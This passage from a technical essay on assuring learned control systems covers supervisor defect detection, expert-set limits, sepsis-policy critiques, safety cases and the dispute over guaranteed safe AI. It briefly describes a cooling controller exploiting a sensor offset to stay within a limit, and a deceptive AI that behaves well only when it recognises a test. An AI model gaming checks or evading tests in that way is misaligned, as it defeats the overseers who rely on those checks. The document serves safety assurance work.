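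Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. An assessor therefore can't rely on supervisors to report when their supervision has failed. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

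People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects.

A visible failure made people more alert only briefly, if at all. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half of the study, up from 28% in the first. They had seen the results of their first three tasks by then, so feedback may have helped, but so may practice.

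The best place to look for a problem may also be getting less informative. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let humans oversee frontier AI systems are weakening.

### Measuring a supervisor

Engineers can plant known faults, as these experiments did, to measure how often a supervisor notices problems. If a supervisor catches 36 planted faults in a row, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the miss rate is still 9.7%. Applying this limit to real faults assumes that they resemble the planted ones and that the supervisor is equally attentive to both.

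The measured rate can then replace a guess in the bound on harm. In the earlier example with 10% doubt about the assumptions, the bound without a supervisor was 10.9%. Suppose that when the assumptions fail, harm is certain unless the supervisor notices, and noticing always prevents it. A supervisor who catches 39% of these failures lowers the bound to 7.0%, and one who catches 13.6% lowers it only to 9.5%.

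Planted faults should be about as rare as real ones. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, two thirds of the tasks contained a fault. The supervisor of a reliable system may see none for months and is probably less attentive than the study's participants were. Engineers can plant faults occasionally during normal work if they can cancel each one before it causes harm.

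## Using domain expertise to set and test limits

A human supervisor may have only seconds to judge an action. Experts can also help before the system runs, by setting limits while there is still time to check them against records and measurements. Their knowledge enters a safety guarantee in five places:

| Expert input | Question about a cooling system | Effect of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
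| List of hazards | What can damage equipment or harm people in the building? | Nothing protects against a missing hazard |
| Forbidden states | Which temperatures, pressures and flows are unacceptable? | The specification permits harm or forbids normal operation |
| Physical limits | How fast can the temperature rise? | The system reacts too late |
| Operating conditions | In what weather and at what load do the limits hold? | Operators rely on the guarantee where it doesn't apply |
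| Variables in the safety model | Which measurements affect whether a limit is crossed? | The model treats a dangerous state as a safe one |

### Eliciting a limit

Engineers can obtain a usable limit from an expert in four steps:

1. Ask for a quantity the expert can interpret. A building manager may not know a Lipschitz constant but may know how long a room takes to overheat.
2. Ask for the evidence behind the answer, and for a range that includes the worst value the expert considers possible.
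3. Translate the answer into the formal assumption, and tell the expert what it would allow and forbid.
4. Test the assumption on records of past incidents.

Take the fastest temperature rise in a room full of servers. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 32°C as the highest temperature that one common class of servers tolerates. Suppose the system checks the temperature every five minutes and backup cooling takes another minute to work. The room can then warm for six minutes before anything stops it. If r is the fastest rise per minute, τ is the delay in minutes and e is the largest sensor error, the room is safe as long as the reading T satisfies

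T + e + r · τ ≤ 32

The engineers ask how long the room would take to warm from 24°C to 32°C if the cooling stopped. The manager says ten minutes, or 0.8°C per minute. When they ask for evidence, the manager recalls a test at half load. At full load the servers give off twice as much heat, so the engineers double the rate to 1.6°C per minute. They then find a pump failure in the records during which the room warmed from 23°C to 29°C in three minutes. That is 2°C per minute, so the corrected rate is also too low.

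Records can refute an upper limit but can't prove one, so the engineers use physics to estimate it. If the servers produce 100 kilowatts of heat and the room holds 1,200 kilograms of air, the air would warm by about 5°C per minute with nothing else absorbing heat. The walls and racks absorb some, so the average temperature should rise more slowly.

The table shows the highest safe reading for each rate, with a sensor error of 0.5°C. The last column assumes a controller that checks every 30 seconds, which cuts the delay to a minute and a half.

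| Source of the rate | Fastest rise per minute | Highest safe reading, 6-minute delay | Highest safe reading, 1.5-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's first answer | 0.8°C | 26.7°C | 30.3°C |
| Corrected for full load | 1.6°C | 21.9°C | 29.1°C |
| Pump failure | 2°C | 19.5°C | 28.5°C |
| Physics | 5°C | 1.5°C | 24.0°C |

With the slow controller, the only limit that physics supports is useless. With the fast one, the engineers can keep the room at 24°C and no longer depend on the manager's memory. They still need sensors near the hottest servers, because one corner can warm faster than the average. They should also check how often the old readings were taken, because a log with one reading every five minutes could miss a three-minute rise.

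### Eighty-three constraints for a cooling plant

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which experts had to supply many such limits at once. DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane let a learning system run the plants that chill water for a university campus and for a site combining shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the system chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps.

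Trane and the facility managers helped to define 59 constraints on these settings and 24 on later measurements. The system enforced them as follows:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all 59 constraints on settings.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and the most extreme value of each constrained measurement over the next 15 minutes.
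3. The system discarded a combination if the average prediction, plus one standard deviation of the ten predictions, crossed a limit.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement among the networks. On 5% of steps it explored.

The constraints on settings were certain to hold because a program can check its own commands. Whether the other 24 held depended on the predictions. Even if the standard deviation captured the whole prediction error and errors were normally distributed, a combination exactly at the margin would have a 16% chance of crossing the limit. The standard deviation measures only how much the networks disagree, and networks trained on the same data can share an error that the standard deviation doesn't show. Luo and colleagues accepted this risk because the 24 constraints allowed small violations.

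The building's own control software checked each command again. If no combination was left, or a violation exceeded its tolerance, the older rule-based controller took over until a person at Trane switched the learning system back on.

In three-month trials, the system used about 9% less energy than the older controller at the university and 13% less at the other site. It stayed within the constraints about as often as the older controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

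### What went wrong with the constraints

The facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. One temperature limit depended on six other values, some of which the managers could change. Sometimes the constraints contradicted each other and left no permitted action. Engineers also found the older controller taking actions that the constraints forbade, and Trane agreed to relax those constraints. Both problems are easy to detect because the system either stops or performs worse than it could, whereas a limit that is too loose goes unnoticed until something goes wrong.

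Sensors caused further trouble. Some were stuck at one value, and some used different units from the constraints. In one case, the water supply could be at most 45°F (7.2°C) as measured by a main sensor, but a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher. The system learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still get a reading of 45°F from the main sensor.

Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor. The correction is safe only if the main sensor is the accurate one, and a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which is wrong. A limit should therefore specify which sensor it refers to and how often that sensor is calibrated.

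### Testing a model against what experts know

Domain expertise also exposed a flaw in the predictions. The older controller had rarely changed its settings, so early networks could predict its data well while ignoring the settings. Such a network has a low average prediction error but is useless for choosing between actions.

Luo and colleagues therefore wrote down a few dozen relationships that experts expected and the data supported. For example, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of 200 tons (a unit of cooling), but less at 800 tons. They tested each network by changing one setting at a time and comparing its response with the expected one. They used the average result as the main criterion for deploying a new network. To get networks that passed, they kept only 50 of the 176 available measurements, even though this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error.

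*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) proposes building such knowledge into the model, for instance by requiring that more coolant flow never reduces the predicted cooling power. This prevents the model from learning some false patterns, but the requirement must be true across the whole operating range. For example, a rule that a second chiller always increases energy use would have been wrong at 800 tons.

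Engineers can also test constraints before handing over control. *LC-Opt* (2025) recommends developing them in a simulator, then running the policy in "shadow mode", where it receives live data but nobody carries out its decisions, and then letting it control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision. Shadow mode can reveal contradictory constraints without risk, but it can't show what an unusual action would lead to, because the old controller is still running the plant.

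A more recent system has run in a production data centre, using a policy learned from existing records. Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 that it achieved energy savings of 14% to 21%, as cited in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). Those savings are little evidence of how its limits would perform in a rare emergency. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

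### What clinicians found in a sepsis policy

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that learned from hospital records how much of each to give. It sorted patients into 750 states, chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours, and earned a reward if the patient survived for 90 days. Its policy scored higher than the clinicians' when evaluated with weighted importance sampling.

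Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that the same evaluation usually also rated giving no drugs at all above the clinicians' treatment, which they considered medically implausible. They also showed a patient whose low blood pressure went untreated for hours in their own version of the system.

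Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this version used a different model and a small, different group of patients. One patient also proves little. They explained that the evaluation of the no-drug policy counts only patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. Their own policy gave more vasopressors than the clinicians did, so they argued that this bias could not explain its score. The explanation is reasonable, but it confirms that the evaluation can give a harmful policy a high score. Komorowski and colleagues also stressed that the system was a proof of concept and not ready for patients.

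They also reported checking the patient model. Simulated stays lasted 14.51 steps on average, compared with 14.42 in the records, and mortality matched almost exactly. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the system from its published code and examined individual cases. They chose cases where the policy was unusually aggressive or the predicted outcome unusually good, and compared the simulated treatment with the patient's medical notes.

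For a patient recovering well from heart surgery, the policy recommended 848 millilitres of fluid and a vasopressor. Clinicians most often gave patients in her state about 30 millilitres and no vasopressors. Only six patients in the records received the recommended treatment, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 13 (8%) died. With no deaths among six patients, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the death rate is 46%, so the data gave no good reason to prefer the aggressive treatment.

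The model also predicted that patients would leave intensive care while still on vasopressors, which made no clinical sense. This happened in 52.8% of the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, compared with 4.9% in the training records. Ji and colleagues traced the problem partly to the program's data preparation, which cut off long stays after 20 steps and treated the cut as the end of the stay. The model therefore learned that even very ill patients might leave at any moment. Short stays were much too common in the simulation, although the average length was about right.

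A second patient died of lung disease and cancer, although all five simulations predicted survival. The model may have lacked information about the cancer. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out that no statistical test can show that the data include everything that affects both treatment and outcome. They recommend asking clinicians what is missing.

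Clinicians should review both the list of measurements and the states those measurements are grouped into. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same measurements into 100 states and changed only the random starting point of the grouping, the resulting policies agreed on just 26% of treatments.

### Rules that lose their meaning

An expert's rule may have exceptions that the expert never mentions. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, worked with clinicians to define four hazards for the AI Clinician. One was giving no vasopressors and almost no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. Clinicians had done this in 54% of such cases in the records. Festor and colleagues suggest that some of these patients were otherwise fairly well and that others were receiving end-of-life care. Another rule forbids the highest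 vasopressor dose when blood pressure is high, but some patients with bleeding around the brain need high blood pressure.

A shield that enforced these rules would sometimes block the right treatment. Festor and colleagues instead added a penalty to the reward, which reduced the policy's hazardous choices only slightly, from 20,079 to 18,929 out of 984,269 decisions.

Rules can also become too strict when engineers formalize them. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of "never collide". Unless the formal version is precise about what other road users may do, standing still may be the only action a car can verify as safe at a junction.

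Engineers can find many of these problems by checking each rule against records of what experts did. Where an expert broke a rule, the engineers can ask whether the rule needs an exception, the records omit the expert's reason, or the expert made a mistake.

### Beyond the experts' experience

Experts know how a plant behaves under its old controller, but a learned policy may run it differently. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google's system surprised operators by using winter weather to produce colder water than normal. An operator who has never run the plant that way has no experience of what could go wrong. Google had restricted the system to a narrow operating range and planned to widen it later.

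In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues took the safe range for each fan and valve from past data and limited how much a setting could change in one step. Where such data is missing, they suggest starting with a cautious range and expanding it gradually. Even when every setting is within its past range, the combination can be new. For example, servers may stay cool with either a slow fan or a nearly closed valve, but overheat with both. Engineers should therefore ask experts about combinations of settings and extend the range in small steps.

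Experts also forget hazards, especially rare ones. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their list of four hazards omits others, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure. To estimate how many hazards are missing, two experts can write separate lists. If one expert lists 20 hazards and the other lists 15, with 10 appearing on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two lists together contain 25 hazards, so about five are missing.

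This calculation assumes that the experts overlook hazards independently. Two people who trained at the same plant will tend to miss the same hazards, and any two experts will tend to miss a hazard that has never occurred, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate. Choosing experts from different sites and professions makes the estimate more credible, but the estimate still won't include hazards that nobody in the field has thought of.

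## Combining the sources into one safety argument

An expert's limit, a monitor and a backup controller each guard against some failures, and each depends on assumptions of its own. A safety case combines them in one argument that other people can examine. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. A safety case for a delivery drone could have these parts:

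- The claim: the drone hits a building on at most one flight in 1,000, over a named district and in winds up to 12 metres per second.
- The argument: a shield blocks every action that could lead to a collision in its model, and a backup controller lands the drone if a monitor finds the model wrong.
- The evidence: the survey behind the map, wind records, braking tests and the shield's proof.
- The remaining doubts: cranes that have gone up since the survey, and faults that no sensor detects.

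In a safety case, the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues object that one proposed framework for advanced AI systems has no such argument, because it rests the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly on evidence. They also object that AI developers tend to base safety cases on tests at the end of development. Aerospace engineers reduce risk through design decisions from the start, and testing is one step among many. Without those earlier decisions, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. An assessor can check for this by asking what the engineers changed because of the safety case.

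### A worked case for reinforcement learning

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, offer standard argument patterns and a process for collecting the evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency brake, follows this process, which produces 34 pieces of evidence. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt it to reinforcement learning in six stages:

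1. Describe the system and its surroundings, and set its safety requirements.
2. Translate these into requirements for the learned policy.
3. Plan the training and testing. A separate verification team writes its own test plan and keeps it from the developers.
4. Train the policy and test it.
5. Let the verification team look for failures.
6. Test the policy inside the complete system and log its errors.

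The example is a simulated delivery vehicle with three requirements. The developers found no problems in their own tests. The table shows what the verification team found in 500 trials with random starting positions, in a formal check of a simplified model, and in 250 trials that started near the obstacle.

| Requirement | Random trials | Model check | Trials near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
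| Reaches the goal on at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 60.4% | 57.6% |
| Spends at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 17.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle on at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails the first two requirements near the obstacle and that the team should return to stage 3. The process worked, because it found a weakness that random trials had missed. The model check missed it too, probably because the team had estimated the model from ordinary simulated trials of the same policy.

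The evidence for the passes is also weaker than it looks. With 500 trials, a success rate of 60.8% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 65%, so the true rate could be below the required 60%. An average of 15.5 steps does not show that every mission stayed within 20. As printed, the formal properties also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they require a collision on at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended version. A model checker cannot catch this kind of mistake, so a person has to compare each formula with the requirement in words.

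### What each source can cover

The table gives examples for the drone.

| Source | A failure it can cover | A failure it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time monitor | Strong wind makes the drone's motion depart from the model | A rotor arm cracks without affecting any measurement |
| Backup controller | The learned policy makes a dangerous choice or responds too late | Ice weakens the motors, which the backup also needs |
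| Closeness to a trusted policy | The learned reward is too high for an action the trusted policy never takes | A new power line crosses the trusted policy's usual route |
| Human supervisor | A hazard missing from the specification develops slowly and in plain view | A collision develops within a second |
| Domain experts | A stated limit conflicts with physics or past incidents | A hazard appears that nobody in the field has met |

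An assessor can draw up a similar table for a real system, with a row for each assumption behind its guarantee. If no source covers an assumption, the full probability that it is false stays in the bound on harm.

### Adding the layers to the bound

The original bound treated harm as certain whenever A, the set of assumptions, was false. Let m be the probability that the monitor misses the failure or raises the alarm too late, and b the probability that the backup fails after a timely alarm. Then

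P(harm) ≤ P(A) · δ + P(not A) · [m + (1 − m) · b]

The earlier example of a monitor and a backup, with δ = 0.01, P(not A) = 0.1, m = 0.2 and b = 0.05, gave a bound of 0.033. But b has to be the backup's failure rate when an assumption is false. If the same broken assumption raises b to 0.5, as ice on the motors might, the bound rises to 0.069.

The formula also helps engineers decide what to improve. When b is 0.05, even a perfect backup lowers the bound only from 0.033 to 0.029, while halving m lowers it to about 0.024. When b is 0.5, halving b lowers the bound from 0.069 to 0.049, while halving m lowers it only to 0.064.

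A single m and b can hide large differences between failures. Suppose the 10% doubt consists of three failures that never occur together:

| Failure | Probability | m | b | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind exceeds its limit | 5% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.73% |
| Ice weakens the motors | 3% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25% |
| The map omits a cable | 2% | 1 | Irrelevant | 2.00% |

Adding the 0.9% from the theorem brings the bound to about 5.9%. Wind accounts for half of the doubt but only an eighth of the bound, so the engineers would gain more from a new survey or an ice detector than from a better wind monitor.

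### Layers that fail together

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule for redundant components. If two components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² uses. For example, if a drone's camera and laser scanner each miss one obstacle in 100, and the misses are independent, both miss one obstacle in 10,000.

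Now suppose that 1% of flights are in fog. In fog each sensor misses half of all obstacles, and in clear air it misses about one in 200. Each still misses about one in 100 overall. But in fog both miss the same obstacle a quarter of the time, so over all flights they both miss about 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 of obstacles, or one in 400. This is 25 times the rate for independent sensors, although neither sensor affects the other.

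The formula that always holds is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) · P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Engineers may replace the last factor with the second layer's ordinary failure rate only if they can show that the two layers fail independently. If they know nothing about how the failures are related, they can only say that both layers failing together is no more likely than the more reliable layer failing.

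Layers can also share hardware. In Nesti and colleagues' design, a program called a hypervisor separates the learned controller from the backup on their shared chip. This protects the backup if the learned controller's operating system crashes or an attacker takes it over, but a power failure or an error in the hypervisor could still stop both. Separate computers would remove some of these shared causes of failure but add weight and use more power.

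Engineers can find shared causes of failure by listing the sensors, power supply, software, training data, physical assumptions and people that each layer depends on, and looking for anything that appears on more than one layer's list. They can then test the later layers with that item failing. For the drone, they would measure how often the backup lands safely with ice on the motors.

### What failure-free trials can show

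If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need about 3/p trials without a failure, which is enough to bring this chance down to 5%.

| Failure rate to support | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

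The two-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals used earlier are stricter and require about 3.7/p trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number of trials required here rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of inferring that a car probably fails less than once in a million miles because it has driven a million miles without needing its test driver. The million miles are weak support for this, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving that far without one. Reaching 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure.

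Trials also provide little evidence about conditions they did not include. Suppose a drone completes 3,000 flights without a failure, 30 of them in icy weather. The upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1% over all flights but 9.5% for icy ones. With no icy flights, the trials alone would set no limit on the failure rate in ice, however many clear-weather flights the engineers added. The system itself can also change the conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them.

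A software update raises the same problem. Trials of the old policy count as evidence about the new one only if the engineers can argue that the update does not affect the behaviour in question.

### Learned flight controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight controllers. In December 2022, learned controllers began flying it for DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the project made 21 test flights up to September 2023. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. The tests included dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots.

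The safety argument had several layers:

1. The agents learned in simulation. At first the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and engineers added one before live flights, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports.
2. The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres, and the two aircraft flew at each other nose to nose only later.
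3. A system of "safety trips" watched more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approached one, the system disconnected the agent, steadied the aircraft and gave control to a safety pilot.
4. The safety pilots could also disconnect the agent themselves.

The Air Current reports that the safety trips were proven in the late 1990s and that the team left them unchanged. The design resembles Simplex, with a person as the final controller. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told the publication that every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normally flying an F-16. That claim is much narrower than saying the learned controllers were safe.

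The argument depends mainly on the safety trips, because they work the same way whatever the agent has learned. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, the trips let one team update an agent and fly it again within hours. In *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), DARPA reported no major problems on the first flights but some differences from simulation.

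Kohler also reports that the pilots never had to use their safety switch during the dogfights. This adds little evidence about the agents. Even if none of the 21 flights needed intervention, the upper limit on the intervention rate would be 13% of flights, and the software kept changing between flights. An assessor would also want to know how often the automatic trips disconnected an agent.

Collisions are the hardest part of the argument. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart, which leaves a safety pilot almost no time to react. Limits on the aircraft's own motion do not account for where the other aircraft is. Avoiding a collision therefore probably depended more on the agents' training, the gradual build-up and the human opponent.

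In the autumn of 2025, at least five new agents flew the X-62A to evade simulated missiles. Aerospace America describes one that turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which made the crew float out of their seats. The crew took over whenever an agent exceeded the safety parameters. According to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), the project also tested algorithms that monitor whether agents perform as they did in simulation.

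### A proved safety layer in flight

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a layer with a formal proof on the same aircraft in September 2024. Their program, Guardrails, repeatedly calculates h, the safety margin that would remain if the aircraft began a backup turn at once. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

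As the system approaches a limit, h falls from a large value to 0 and λ rises from close to 0 to 1, so control passes from the pilot to the backup. The constant β determines how early the backup starts to intervene.

A human pilot, not a learned controller, flew these tests and deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails completed all 14 test points and kept the aircraft within its altitude limits and out of forbidden airspace. However, the load on the aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The program had kept its own commands within the limit, but the real actuators behaved in more complicated ways than the model assumed. An extra margin would solve this.

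The model also ignored wind and changes in airspeed. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, a hazard the proof did not cover. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the model. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a similar filter supervising a controller trained by reinforcement learning in an X-62A simulation.

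More recent tests have covered a wider range of conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A had not used real-world sensors or faced uncooperative opponents. In April 2026, agents used live infrared data to intercept other aircraft, and *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) reports that tests that month also included new safety rules to keep agents within user-set limits.

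The Air Force plans to field more than a thousand uncrewed combat aircraft, and the X-62A tests are meant to help develop them. The X-62A's record depends on a trained pilot to take over after a safety trip. The uncrewed aircraft will have no one aboard to do this, so their engineers will need an automatic backup and new evidence for its failure rate b.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend formal guarantees to powerful AI systems in open environments. They propose three components: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. A shield is a small example of the same idea.

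Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Failure-free trials bound the failure rate only if they resemble actual use, but an attacker looks for the inputs that fail, and a deceptive system might behave well only when it recognizes a test. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory helped bring the rate below 0.4%. This is a good argument for theory, though bridge builders did not need a model of everything a bridge might affect.

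In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. One related proposal would require machines that make DNA to have a proof that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that biologists do not know enough to write the model this proof would need, and he would rather researchers studied specific threats directly. Andrew Dickson makes a similar point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), using the Perseverance Mars lander as an example. Engineers verified its software, but the proof did not cover the physical landing or a short circuit in the computer.

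Hatfield-Dodds also argues that neural networks are far too large to verify. This objection is weaker against designs that check the system's outputs, because a shield can block a dangerous action without any proof about the network that selected it.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, accepts that guarantees apply only to a model. It argues that the model can be imprecise as long as it includes everything that can really happen. For example, a model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. If observations contradict the model, a monitor can switch to a backup. The reply adds that every approach to safety makes assumptions, and that in this one they are at least explicit.

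The main disagreement is whether anyone can write such a model for an open environment. The model has to include every relevant hazard and still leave the system something useful to do. For a server room, physics sets a limit on heating that a fast controller can work with. For an AI agent with internet access, nobody has a comparable limit on what other people and programs may do in response. The reply depends on AI tools making models and proofs much easier to produce. They may do so, but engineers would still need evidence that the model omits nothing important.

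The two sides disagree less in practice than their titles suggest, since both favour a mixture of methods and the reply itself relies on monitors and backups. Layered evidence does not generally solve the problem of rare catastrophes either, because supporting a claim that they occur at most once in a million trials takes about three million representative trials. Engineers who have neither a defensible model nor that many trials can restrict what the system is able to do until one of the two becomes feasible.

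*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, for machines such as driverless cars and drones, formal proofs be reserved for components and connections that are simple enough to specify. The rest would be tested, and the whole system would run under a monitor with a verified backup. Each learned component would have a written contract listing its assumptions, and would report "unknown" when an assumption fails. The paper lists how to combine proofs, tests and run-time records into one argument as an open problem.
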